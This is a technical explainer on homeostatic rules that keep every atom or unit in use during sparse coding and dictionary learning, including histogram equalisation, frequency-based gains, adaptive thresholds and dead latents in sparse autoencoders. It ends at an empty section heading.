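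Suppose atom 1 has had coefficients above 0.9 on 40% of past inputs, and atom 2 has had coefficients above 0.5 on only 5%. A new input gives atom 1 a score of 0.9 and atom 2 a score of 0.5. Plain matching pursuit picks atom 1. COMP picks atom 2 because its score is at the 0.95 quantile of its past coefficients, while atom 1's score is only at the 0.60 quantile of its own.

The winner's coefficient is its actual match score, 0.5, rather than the transformed value of 0.95, so the reconstruction stays accurate. But a coefficient of 0.5 removes only 0.25 from the residual energy, whereas atom 1 would have removed 0.81. Perrinet accepts that the error falls faster in plain matching pursuit when the dictionary is held fixed.

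In a sparse code the curves are much closer to 1 than in this example, because most coefficients are zero. If an atom wins on 3% of inputs, its curve starts at 0.97. If another wins on one input in a thousand, its curve starts at 0.999, so even a weak match outranks all of the first atom's coefficients except those in its top 0.1% of inputs. If an atom stops winning, its curve rises towards 1 for every positive score. The curve therefore depends on both how often an atom wins and how large its coefficients are, which variance cannot separate.

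The rule would also free the stuck atom in the earlier two-atom example. If the inputs vary a little in strength, a typical score for atom 1 falls near the middle of its past scores, at about 0.5 on its curve. Atom 2 never wins, so its curve approaches 1. Atom 2 is therefore selected for the first input and starts to turn towards it.

The transformation has to come before the selection. Perrinet points out that equalising the coefficients after an ordinary matching pursuit would make their distributions uniform but leave the sequence of winners unchanged, so the same atoms would learn as before.

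The full learning algorithm, which he calls adaptive Sparse Spike Coding (aSSC), runs as follows.

1. Give every atom the same arbitrary cumulative curve $z_i$ and a random direction, with length 1.
2. Draw an input $x$, set all coefficients to zero and compute the match scores $\bar a_i = \langle x, d_i \rangle$.
3. Pick the atom $i^*$ with the largest $z_i(\bar a_i)$ and set its coefficient to $\bar a_{i^*}$.
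4. Correct every match score for the part of the input now explained: $\bar a_j \leftarrow \bar a_j - a_{i^*} \langle d_{i^*}, d_j \rangle$. The winner's own score becomes zero.
5. Subtract $a_{i^*}^2$ from the residual energy, and return to step 3 if the energy is still above a threshold.
6. Apply the usual learning step to the atoms, including the renormalisation.
7. Update every curve at every value $a$, then return to step 2:

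$$z_i(a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_h)\, z_i(a) + \eta_h\, [a_i \le a]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For natural images, Perrinet uses the absolute values of the scores and coefficients in steps 3 and 7, because an atom can describe a light edge on a dark background or the reverse.

For example, an atom might have $z_i(0.5)$ = 0.95 with a rate $\eta_h$ of 0.01. If it wins the next input with a coefficient of 0.7, the bracket is 0 at $a$ = 0.5 and $z_i(0.5)$ falls to 0.9405. If it loses, its coefficient is zero, the bracket is 1 and $z_i(0.5)$ rises to 0.9505. Each loss raises the curve slightly, and each win lowers it at values of $a$ below the winning coefficient. The bias in DeSieno's conscience has a similar effect, but it doesn't depend on how large the winning scores are.

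The moving average covers about $1/\eta_h$ learning steps. Perrinet recommends that the cumulative functions adapt faster than the atoms, so that they describe the current dictionary rather than an earlier one. A working note, *testing COMPs-Pcum* (2017), concludes that these functions seem to work but have to change smoothly during learning.

Perrinet argues that all atoms will win equally often because every transformed score has the same uniform distribution. That would follow if the scores were independent, but atoms overlap and their scores are related. If one atom's transformed score were always 0.1 above another's, except that values passing 1 started again from 0, both scores would be uniform, yet the first atom would win nine times out of ten. The curves and coefficients also depend on each other, a circularity that Perrinet acknowledges in the 2019 paper and handles by updating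 the curves slowly. The zeros help too, because the curve of an atom that loses too often rises until the atom starts to win. In his 2019 simulations, the selection probabilities did become equal.

### The information argument for equal selection

Perrinet justifies equal selection by treating the atoms as neurons that send spikes. A spike is either present or absent, and the receiver learns mainly which neuron sent it. He therefore charges each active atom a fixed amount, $\lambda$, whatever the size of its coefficient:

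$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero coefficients. Picking one of $N$ atoms takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or 8.3 bits for 324 atoms.

Each selection conveys the full 8.3 bits only if all the atoms are equally likely to win. If half of all selections go to ten atoms and half to the other 314, with equal use within each group, the entropy of a selection is 6.8 bits, so about 1.5 of the 8.3 bits are redundant. If the same atom won every time, the receiver could predict each selection, so it would convey no information.

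This argument assumes that every selection takes the same number of bits. A file-compression program can assign short codes to common atoms and long codes to rare ones, so it would need only about 6.8 bits per selection for the uneven dictionary. For compression, uneven use is therefore an advantage for the same number of selections. Perrinet's assumption suits a population of neurons better, if each spike carries a similar, limited amount of information.

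If a receiver interprets every atom's activity with the same table, the table will be accurate only when the atoms' coefficients have similar distributions. Selecting atoms equally often helps, but their coefficients also need to be similar in size when they are active. Histogram equalisation evens out both selection frequency and coefficient size, and Perrinet tested both in his experiments.

### The 2010 experiment

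Perrinet trained three dictionaries of 324 atoms each on 16 by 16 pixel patches from the whitened natural images used for SparseNet. He trained the first with SparseNet, using its gradient-based coding step and variance rule, and the second with aSSC. For the third, he ran aSSC with $\eta_h$ set to zero, which kept the curves identical and reduced the coding step to plain matching pursuit. He examined the dictionaries after 20,000 learning steps and measured their efficiency on 100,000 patches.

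Comparing aSSC with and without homeostasis isolates the effect of homeostasis, because nothing else changed. SparseNet also differs from aSSC in its coding step.

| Training method | Error for a given number of active atoms | Error when the receiver knows only the order of selection |
|---|---|---|
| aSSC with histogram equalisation | Low | Lowest |
| SparseNet with the variance rule | Similar to aSSC | Intermediate |
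| aSSC without homeostasis | Slightly higher | Highest by a wide margin |

All the methods produced edge-like atoms. SparseNet's were thin and localised, while those from aSSC were broader and more varied. Without homeostasis, the dictionary also contained less localised atoms and fine, repetitive patterns that suit textures. Perrinet explains that these atoms learned less because they match many patches only weakly, so the atoms for salient edges were usually selected instead. With homeostasis, they are selected more often, learn more and become edge-like, and no texture atoms remained at the end.

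To measure the ordinary error, Perrinet coded the patches with plain matching pursuit, using each of the dictionaries. The dictionary trained without homeostasis did slightly worse than the others. This is a little surprising, because it was trained with the same coding method used in the test, and that method reduces the error faster than COMP on any fixed dictionary. He concludes that training without homeostasis got stuck in a local minimum, much as it does in the two-atom example. The difference was too small to make a strong case for homeostasis by itself.

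The larger difference appeared with rank-based decoding, in which the receiver never sees the coefficients. It knows only which atoms the coding step selected and in what order, and estimates each coefficient from its position. With ranks $r$ counted from zero, the estimate for the atom at rank $r$ is

$$\hat a_{o(r)} = z_{o(r)}^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)$$

where $o(r)$ is the atom selected at that rank. For the tenth atom selected out of 324, $r$ is 9 and the receiver looks up the value at the 97.2nd percentile of that atom's coefficients. If this value is 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 regardless of the true coefficient.

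This kind of decoding works poorly when atoms are used unevenly. The 97.2nd percentile is a fairly large coefficient for an atom that is active on 20% of inputs, but it is zero for an atom active on 0.1%, so the receiver would ignore a real selection of that atom. Perrinet computed separate curves for each dictionary from natural patches, but that cannot remove the problem. In his results, the dictionary trained without homeostasis had a much larger reconstruction error, and its error fell more slowly as the number of selections grew.

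The test is relevant to his theory of spiking neurons, but its design favours histogram equalisation because training with aSSC ranks atoms by their percentiles and the decoder turns ranks back into percentiles. A system that stores the coefficients themselves does not need such a decoder, so the small difference in ordinary error is the better guide for it.

SparseNet's intermediate result suggests that its variance rule regulated selection fairly well, despite the faults described above. Perrinet reaches the same conclusion but notes that the rule needed careful tuning. By his count, SparseNet has five more parameters to set than aSSC, three for its penalty and two for its homeostasis. The rate $\eta_h$ in aSSC worked over a wide range of values.

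By the end of training, the gain functions of all the atoms had become very similar, and Perrinet reports that coding can then do without them. If every atom has the same increasing gain function, the atom with the largest score also has the largest transformed score, so COMP and matching pursuit pick the same atom. This form of homeostasis is therefore needed only during training, when it somewhat reduces accuracy on individual inputs. Coding with the finished dictionary can use matching pursuit, which converges faster, without a correction.

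### The 2019 comparison

Nine years later Perrinet repeated the comparison at a larger scale, with 676 atoms and patches of 21 by 21 pixels. The coding step selected 21 atoms for each patch, so the target selection frequency for each atom was 21/676, or about 3.1%. He compared renormalisation alone, the variance rule from SparseNet, and histogram equalisation, and ran each ten times.

Histogram equalisation ended with the lowest cost. According to the caption of the main plot, the variance rule converged about as well as learning without homeostasis, although Perrinet later describes it as more efficient. Perrinet also varied the learning rates of the atoms and of the homeostasis over a 16-fold range and found histogram equalisation robust throughout.

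What this result means depends on what the cost contains. Perrinet adds a term to the cost from his earlier paper:

$$F = \Big\langle \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0 + \mu W \Big\rangle, \qquad W = \sum_i \int_{a \ge 0} \big| P_i(a) - \bar P(a) \big| \, da$$

Here $P_i$ is the cumulative distribution of atom $i$'s coefficients, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions over all atoms. $W$ adds up how far each atom's distribution is from the average, and $\mu$ sets the weight of $W$. Suppose there are two atoms whose coefficients are always 1 when active, and one is active on 4% of inputs and the other on 2%. Each distribution then differs from the average by 0.01 between 0 and 1, so $W$ is 0.02. If both atoms were active on 3% of inputs, $W$ would be zero.

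According to the caption, the plotted cost is this full $F$, including $W$. Histogram equalisation is designed to make the distributions alike, so it lowers $W$ almost by definition. Every method uses 21 atoms per patch, so the middle term is the same for all of them, and differences in cost come only from the squared error and $W$. A dictionary could therefore have a lower plotted cost than another that rebuilds images equally well, because its atoms were used more evenly.

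Perrinet describes the fall in the cost $F$ as faster convergence of the representation error, but a plot of $F$ doesn't show this unless the squared error is plotted separately. He concludes more cautiously that at convergence "the coding accuracy did not vary much", while homeostasis changed the learned features qualitatively. Much of the advantage in $F$ therefore probably came from $W$. This also fits the 2010 experiment, where the dictionaries learned with and without homeostasis differed only slightly in ordinary error.

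The variance rule may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. The 2019 paper prints the update with the ratio $V_i / V_{\text{goal}}$, as above, but applies the resulting factor to the atom's match score. In SparseNet, the factor sets the atom's length, so a high variance leads to smaller coefficients. Applied to the match score with a positive $\alpha$, the same formula would give a high-variance atom a larger gain and make it win even more often. If the simulation used the formula as printed, its weak result is little evidence about SparseNet's actual rule. The comparison is fair if the printed sign is a misprint and the simulation used the opposite one.

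Experiments with other coding methods also found that homeostasis changes the learned features. Boutin and Perrinet (2017), in *Efficient learning of sparse image representations using homeostatic regulation*, combined the same learning rule with least-angle regression, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, each with and without homeostasis. The coding method made little difference, but homeostasis gave a more homogeneous set of orientation-selective atoms, which they judged closer to cells in the mammalian visual cortex. In the 2019 paper, the evidence for this is partly visual, with 18 of the 676 atoms shown for each method, drawn from the most and least often selected. This is a sensible way to show imbalance, since starved atoms would be among the least selected, but it doesn't measure how useful the features are for any later task.

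The selection frequencies are firmer evidence. Histogram equalisation made them equal at convergence, while the distributions of coefficients remained more variable under the other two methods. Equal selection frequencies directly serve a researcher who wants every atom to keep learning, regardless of the error.

Setting gains from the distribution of coefficients requires the algorithm to store and update a complete curve for every atom. With 100 points per curve, 676 atoms need 67,600 numbers, compared with 676 if each atom has a single gain. Perrinet adds that biological neurons seem to use a simple gain control rather than a whole curve. In the same paper, he proposes a less demanding rule that sets one gain per atom from its selection frequency.

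## Gains, gates and thresholds set from how often a unit fires

Like DeSieno's conscience, a rule based on selection frequency needs only one running estimate for each unit:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\eta_h)\,p_i + \eta_h f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the current batch that selected unit $i$, and $\eta_h$ is again the homeostatic rate. An algorithm can use this estimate to exclude an overused unit from the competition (a gate), to multiply its match score (a gain), or to change the input level it needs to become active (a threshold).

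### Equiprobable matching pursuit

Fredrik Sandin and Sergio Martin-del-Campo added a gate to matching pursuit in *Dictionary Learning with Equiprobable Matching Pursuit*. They worked with sound, where an atom is a short waveform that the coding step can place at any moment in a recording. The pursuit chooses an atom and a position together, so it can use the same atom hundreds of times in a few seconds. With the gate, it picks the best match only among atoms that have not yet filled their quota. Coding stops when every atom has filled its quota.

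Sandin and Martin-del-Campo mainly used one selection for every 20 samples of sound ($p$ = 0.05). A five-second window of music at 44,100 samples per second therefore has about 11,000 selections, an average of about 345 for each of 32 atoms. The quota is based on uses per sample because nearly every atom appears somewhere in a window that long.

The experiments compared plain and orthogonal matching pursuit, each with and without the gate. All four methods started from the same random atoms and made the same number of selections. The training data were a 155-second rock track and a 26-second recording of zebra finch song, from which the algorithm drew five-second windows at random.

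On the rock track, the gate slowed learning at first, probably because spreading the selections over all the atoms gives each one fewer chances to improve. But after about 1,000 seconds of training sound, plain matching pursuit with the gate had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than orthogonal matching pursuit without it, even though the orthogonal version fits its coefficients more carefully. Dictionaries of 64 atoms took longer to train and overtook those of 32 after about 2,000 seconds. The quota also applied to the gated methods during the test and sometimes ruled out the best match, so their advantage must come from better atoms.

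Sandin and Martin-del-Campo also added random noise to the track. When the noise's standard deviation was at most a tenth of the signal's, the gated methods removed the noise about as well as orthogonal matching pursuit and far better than plain matching pursuit. With more noise, they did better than orthogonal matching pursuit.

The gate also made both pursuits faster, probably because atoms that have filled their quota drop out of the search. With windows of 200,000 samples, gated orthogonal matching pursuit took about as long as plain matching pursuit without the gate.

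The entropy of the selections shows how unevenly the atoms were used without the gate. The table also lists the effective number of atoms, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits.

| Signal | Atoms | Matching pursuit | Orthogonal matching pursuit | Either method with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsong | 32 | 3.5 bits (11 atoms) | 3.6 bits (12 atoms) | 5.0 bits (32 atoms) |
| Rock music | 32 | 3.5 bits (11 atoms) | 4.1 bits (17 atoms) | 5.0 bits (32 atoms) |
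| Rock music | 64 | 4.7 bits (26 atoms) | 5.2 bits (37 atoms) | 6.0 bits (64 atoms) |

The gate guarantees the values in the last column, so they are not evidence of a better dictionary. The evidence for better reconstruction comes from one song, used for both training and testing. For birdsong, Sandin and Martin-del-Campo report only selection counts and entropy. They recommend using the gate only during learning, and only when the signal has more distinct components than the dictionary has atoms.

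### Perrinet's gain rule

A quota for each window suits long recordings, but an image patch uses only a few atoms, once each. Perrinet therefore rewrote the gate in 2019 to use the running estimate $p_i$. An atom's gain is 1 while $p_i$ is below $p_0(1+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, and 0 otherwise.

This gate is abrupt. An atom just over the limit can't win however well it matches, while one just under it competes at full strength. A starved atom gets no help except the temporary absence of its rivals. Perrinet's own rule, Homeostasis on Activation Probability, replaces the gate with a graded gain:

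$$g_i = \frac{\log p_i}{\log p_0}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \; g_i\,\bar a_i$$

As in histogram equalisation, the winner's coefficient is still its actual match score $\bar a_i$. Perrinet's target frequency is 21/676, or about 0.031. An atom at this frequency has a gain of exactly 1, while an atom with a frequency of 0.10 has a gain of 0.66 and one with a frequency of 0.001 has a gain of 1.99.

The formula follows if match scores have an exponential distribution. Suppose an atom wins whenever its score passes a level $T$, and its average score is $s_i$. Its selection frequency is then $p_i = e^{-T/s_i}$. A gain $g$ multiplies the average score, which changes the frequency to

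$$e^{-T/(g s_i)} = p_i^{1/g}$$

Setting this equal to $p_0$ and solving for $g$ gives Perrinet's rule. For the atom at 0.10, a gain of 0.66 would bring the frequency down to the intended 0.031.

This calculation treats $p_i$ as the frequency without gain, but the algorithm measures it with the gain in place. The correction therefore weakens as it takes effect. If the atoms and the level $T$ stay fixed, an atom whose frequency would be 0.10 without gain settles at about 0.059, and one whose frequency would be 0.001 settles at about 0.0075. Only learning can close the rest of the gap, as the extra selections train the rarely selected atom to match the data better.

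If an atom is never selected, its gain keeps growing. Each update multiplies $p_i$ by $1-\eta_h$, so its logarithm falls and the gain rises in equal steps. With $\eta_h$ = 0.01 and a target of 0.031, the gain goes from 1 to 2 in about 345 updates and reaches 3 after another 345. As long as the atom has some positive match scores, it will eventually win an input.

Perrinet compared these rules over ten runs each. The gate performed about as well as SparseNet's variance rule, or slightly better, and the graded gain came closer to histogram equalisation. The comparison again used the full cost $F$, so the ranking reflects how evenly the rules spread activity more than how well they reconstruct the input.

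Perrinet also tried the gain in a single-layer convolutional network with 20 kernels, trained on the ATT face database. A kernel is a small atom that the network matches against every position in an image. With normalisation alone, some kernels were active much more often than others. When training started from the same kernels but used the gain, their activation probabilities converged. He left open whether kernels trained this way improve image classification.

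### Repairing the two-atom example

In the earlier two-atom example, where atom 1 won both inputs, the gain rule lets atom 2 win one. Atom 2 lost the input at 0 degrees by 0.5 to 0.707, so it can win this input only if its gain is more than 1.41 times atom 1's.

Each input selects one of two atoms, so the target frequency is 0.5. Suppose both estimates start there and $\eta_h$ is 0.1.

| Wins by atom 1 | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Gain ratio $g_2/g_1$ |
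|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.74 |

After atom 1 has won twice, the ratio is high enough for atom 2 to win the next input at 0 degrees. The adjusted scores are 0.53 for atom 1 and 0.65 for atom 2, so atom 2 wins and starts to learn. Atom 1 still wins the input at 90 degrees, because atom 2's score there is negative and no gain can change its sign.

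With a learning rate of 0.01, this win turns atom 2 by only about a quarter of a degree. It also raises $p_2$ to 0.46 and lowers the gain ratio to 1.23, so atom 1 would win if the same input came next. But one more win by atom 1 raises the ratio to 1.61, and atom 2 can win again. Atom 2 gradually turns towards 0 degrees while atom 1 turns towards 90. Once atom 2 is closer to the first input than atom 1 is, it wins that input even with equal gains, and both gains return to about 1.

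The gate can also bring atom 2 back into use, but less smoothly. With a tolerance of 5%, it excludes atom 1 as soon as $p_1$ passes 0.525, which happens after atom 1 is selected once. If the next input is at 90 degrees, atom 1 can't be selected and atom 2 doesn't match, so the input gets no code.

### Adaptive thresholds in Foldiak's network

Matching pursuit has to compare the scores of all the atoms to find the highest. Peter Foldiak's 1990 network doesn't need this comparison, because each unit has its own threshold and adjusts it based on its own activity. The University of Miyazaki lecture notes *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009) give the network's equations and results.

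The inputs $x_j$ are 0 or 1. Unit $i$ receives them through weights $q_{ij}$, and active units inhibit one another through connections of strength $W_{ij}$. For each input, the activities settle according to

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = f\Big(\sum_j q_{ij} x_j - \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij} y_j - \theta_i\Big) - y_i$$

where $f$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The network then treats each unit as either on ($y_i$ = 1) or off ($y_i$ = 0) and applies three learning rules:

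$$\Delta q_{ij} = \eta_q\, y_i\,(x_j - q_{ij})$$

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta_W\,(y_i y_j - p_0^2)$$

$$\Delta \theta_i = \eta_\theta\,(y_i - p_0)$$

The weight rule is Hebbian. It strengthens connections between active inputs and active units, and moves a unit's weights towards the average of the inputs that activate it. The inhibition rule, which Foldiak called anti-Hebbian, increases the inhibition between two units if they are both active more often than $p_0^2$, the rate expected if they fired independently at the target frequency. This pushes them towards different features.

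The threshold rule provides the homeostasis. With $p_0$ = 1/8 and $\eta_\theta$ = 0.02, a unit's threshold rises by 0.0175 each time the unit is active and falls by 0.0025 each time it is silent. The two balance when the unit is active on one input in eight. A silent unit's threshold keeps falling until the unit becomes active, so the unit can't stay dead. As the frequency approaches the target, the threshold stays at whatever level holds the frequency there, whereas Perrinet's gain returns to a neutral value. The threshold can therefore equalise use even if the weights stop changing.

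Foldiak tested the network, which had 16 units, on images of lines. Each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical lines on an 8 by 8 grid appeared independently with probability 1/8. Over about 1,200 presentations, the units came to specialise in individual lines. The test suits the rule unusually well because there are as many units as lines. A replication on notebook.community also uses a target of 1/8, which matches the frequency of every line.

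His other test used 82 printed characters on a grid of 120 pixels. Each character appeared as often as it occurs in an English text, and the network coded them with 16 units. After training, it used 48 different codes, each with no more than four active units. Some characters shared a code, such as k, B, R and F, but the network lost little information. The entropy of the codes was 4.22 bits, compared with 4.34 bits for the characters. Frequent characters tended to get codes with fewer active units.

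The codes were also much less redundant than the images. The entropies of the individual pixels add up to 24.14 bits, over five times the information in the characters. The entropies of the 16 units add up to 5.86 bits, about 39% more than the information in the codes, so the units were closer to independent than the pixels. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, describe the result as a sparse code with low information loss, learned with the help of a "local threshold control mechanism".

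### SAILnet and natural images

Foldiak's design led to a series of sparse coding networks, which Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace from models with continuous firing rates to spiking models. One of the spiking models is SAILnet (Sparse And Independent Local network). Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, used it to test whether rules like Foldiak's could learn the features of natural images that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

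Each SAILnet unit has an internal voltage $u_i$, which the image charges up and the spikes of other units push down:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_k q_{ik} x_k - \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij}\, y_j(t) - u_i$$

When the voltage passes $\theta_i$, the unit emits a spike and the voltage returns to zero. The simulation runs for 50 time steps per image and counts the spikes of each unit, $n_i$. The learning rules are

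$$\Delta q_{ik} = \eta_q\, n_i\,(x_k - n_i q_{ik})$$

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta_W\,(n_i n_j - p_0^2)$$

$$\Delta \theta_i = \eta_\theta\,(n_i - p_0)$$

with negative values of $W_{ij}$ set to zero. The target $p_0$ is a number of spikes per image, 0.05 in the main experiment. Because a unit can spike more than once, this is close to a selection frequency but not identical to it.

All of this information is available at the connection or unit that changes. The usual sparse coding update depends on the error of the whole reconstruction, which a single synapse could not know. SAILnet's weight rule subtracts only the unit's own contribution, $n_i q_{ik}$. Averaged over images, the usual rule would also subtract

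$$\sum_{j \ne i} \langle n_i n_j \rangle\, q_{jk}$$

If the units are uncorrelated and all fire at the target rate, $\langle n_i n_j \rangle$ is $p_0^2$, or 0.0025. The factor on the unit's own weight, $\langle n_i^2 \rangle$, is at least 0.05, because spike counts are whole numbers, which are never larger than their squares. The other units' weights also have mixed signs and tend to cancel. The missing term is therefore small, and the local rule approximates the usual one. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that homeostasis and inhibition both keep units in use and create the conditions under which local learning reduces the reconstruction error.

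They also interpret SAILnet's thresholds as Lagrange multipliers for the problem of minimising reconstruction error while every unit fires at the rate $p_0$. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on a constraint, and a standard way to solve such a problem is to adjust each weight until its constraint holds. SAILnet's inhibitory connections play the same role for the constraints on correlations.

The main network had 1,536 units, six for every pixel in the 16 by 16 patches it learned from. The patches came from the whitened natural images used for SparseNet. After about 200 million image presentations, the units had learned small unoriented spots, localised striped patches and long edges. Zylberberg and colleagues found the same diversity of shapes in recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They did not run the network without adaptive thresholds, so the comparison supports the whole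 set of rules but doesn't isolate the effect of homeostasis.

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) isolated the effect of adaptive thresholds on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. He adjusted each hidden unit's threshold to move its activity rate towards 0.12, with a step size of 0.01. On two small classification tasks, this gave the strongest and most consistent benefit of the mechanisms he tested, which also included gains and inhibition between units. These networks learned from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that adaptive thresholds improve a dictionary.

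### When a gain and a threshold are equivalent

A gain and a threshold are interchangeable if a unit becomes active whenever its input $s_i$, multiplied by its gain $g_i$, exceeds a fixed positive level $T$. The condition $g_i s_i > T$ is the same as $s_i > T/g_i$, so doubling the gain selects the same inputs as halving the threshold.

The equivalence fails when the level is zero. A positive gain never changes the sign of a ReLU latent's pre-activation, so it can't change whether the latent is active. A rule that controls how often such a latent fires therefore has to change its bias, as some methods for sparse autoencoders do.

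In a competition, a gain and a threshold can select different winners. With gains, the winner has the largest $g_i s_i$, and with thresholds it has the largest $s_i - \theta_i$. In the two-atom example, atom 2 wins the input at 0 degrees if its gain is 1.5 times atom 1's or its threshold is 0.25 lower. But the two corrections behave differently if the input's contrast changes.

| Contrast of the input | Score of atom 1 | Score of atom 2 | Winner with a gain ratio of 1.5 | Winner with a threshold difference of 0.25 |
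|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.354 | 0.25 | Atom 2 | Atom 2 |
| Original | 0.707 | 0.5 | Atom 2 | Atom 2 |
| Double | 1.414 | 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 1 |

The gain has the same effect at every contrast, while the threshold difference helps atom 2 most on faint inputs, from which it also learns the least. But a low threshold can activate a unit whose match score is zero, which no gain can do. This brings back units that match nothing in the data, although they may at first learn from inputs unrelated to their current directions.

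The firing rates that SAILnet's thresholds produce depend on image contrast. When Zylberberg and colleagues stopped all learning in the trained network and divided every pixel value by three, the units charged up more slowly and the distribution of firing rates shifted towards zero. In matching pursuit with fixed gains and a fixed number of selections, the same change would scale all the scores equally and leave the selections unchanged.

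A network can also adapt both quantities. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, gave each unit the output

$$y_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_i h_i - \theta_i)}}$$

where $h_i$ is the input from the image minus the inhibition from other units. Their rule aims for an exponential distribution of outputs with a set mean $\bar y$, which carries the most information for that mean:

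$$\Delta g_i = \eta_I\Big(\frac{1}{g_i} + h_i - \Big(2 + \frac{1}{\bar y}\Big) h_i y_i + \frac{1}{\bar y}\, h_i y_i^2\Big)$$

$$\Delta \theta_i = -\eta_I\Big(1 - \Big(2 + \frac{1}{\bar y}\Big) y_i + \frac{1}{\bar y}\, y_i^2\Big)$$

With a target mean of 0.005, an output near zero lowers the threshold by about $\eta_I$, and an output of 0.5 raises it by about 50 times as much. Adapting the threshold alone could set the mean activity, but the shape of the distribution also depends on the gain, which controls how steeply the output rises with the input. Gerhard and colleagues point out that an earlier model adapted only the threshold, and its designers had to set the gain by hand to get a similar distribution. With both rules, 100 units learned localised striped filters from natural images, and 20 units each learned a different line in a version of Foldiak's test.

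### Choosing the time scale

Homeostasis has to be slow enough for a unit's firing frequency to be estimated reliably. At a target frequency of 0.031, a unit fires about once in 32 inputs. If the estimate is updated after every input and $\eta_h$ is 0.1, its typical random error is about 0.04, which is larger than the frequency itself. With $\eta_h$ = 0.001, the error is about 0.004, or 12% of the target. If firings are independent, reducing the error to 10% takes a window $1/\eta_h$ of about $50/p_0$ inputs, in which a unit is expected to be selected about 50 times. Perrinet's batches of 256 patches reduce the noise because each update averages over about eight expected selections per atom.

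Homeostasis also has to be fast compared with learning. An atom with a learning rate of 0.01 needs roughly 280 wins to match its input well, by the earlier calculation, and a window of 50 expected selections can detect an imbalance well before then. With a learning rate of 0.1, the atom would need only about 28 wins, so it could gain a large advantage over other atoms before the estimate became reliable. The window and the learning time are both measured in selections, so this comparison doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

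A correction that is too fast can overshoot even without random error. Suppose the gain rule used only the frequency in the latest batch, the batch was very large, and an atom had a natural frequency of 0.10. The rule would give the atom a gain of 0.66, which would lower its frequency to the target of 0.031. Its gain would then return to 1 and its frequency to 0.10, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. With small batches, the winner would depend largely on which atoms happened to have won recently, so atoms would learn from inputs that match them poorly.

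If the correction is too slow, units that win often learn more, and so win even more often, before it can take effect. According to Foldiak's paper, as quoted in the notebook.community replication, he first ran the network for 100 cycles with only the thresholds changing, so that they could reach stable values before learning began. He also noted that the feedforward weights must change much more slowly than the thresholds and the inhibition. Zylberberg and colleagues followed this advice in SAILnet, ending training with rates of 0.001 for the weights, 0.01 for the thresholds and 0.1 for the inhibition. Every change to the weights can disturb the firing rates and correlations, and SAILnet's local learning rule is accurate only while both stay near their targets.

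Large threshold steps can make firing rates less uniform across units. After training, Zylberberg and colleagues switched off learning and measured firing rates on 50,000 patches. Although every unit had the same target, the rates had a fairly broad, roughly lognormal distribution. The sample was large enough to rule out measurement noise as the main cause. They attribute the spread to the learning steps, which keep moving each threshold above and below its ideal value, so some thresholds are too high and others too low when learning stops. Smaller learning rates narrowed the distribution but did not change its general shape.

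The workable range of speeds can still be wide. Gerhard and colleagues varied one setting at a time and recorded which values still let their network learn. With a weight learning rate of 0.01, the homeostatic rate could be from 0.01 to 0.2 for natural images and from 0.01 to 0.1 for lines. The two rates apply to different quantities, so their ratio is only a rough guide to relative speed.

Biological neurons have counterparts to both corrections. In synaptic scaling, a neuron strengthens or weakens all its excitatory inputs by about the same factor, which acts like a gain. In intrinsic plasticity, it changes its own excitability, which can shift its threshold, its gain or both. According to *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* (2023), homeostatic processes take hours or days, but theoretical models need them to act at least as fast as Hebbian learning. Zenke and Gerstner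 (2017) report in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* that existing models become unstable in simulations when homeostasis is as slow as in experiments, unless the models include further controls. They suggest that the brain also has faster mechanisms, such as one that weakens synapses when a neuron fires at a high rate.

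## How latents die in sparse autoencoders

In a large sparse autoencoder, dead latents can outnumber live ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three autoencoders that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized language model, and counts a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

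More recent figures for language models are lower, at least with countermeasures. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, partly with AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses an auxiliary loss and reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. But *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of latents are dead in standard ReLU autoencoders with only 4,000 latents.

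How many latents die also depends on the network under study. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on many networks. Almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. The autoencoders' settings were identical throughout, so the difference has to come from the activations.

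### Why a silent latent stops learning

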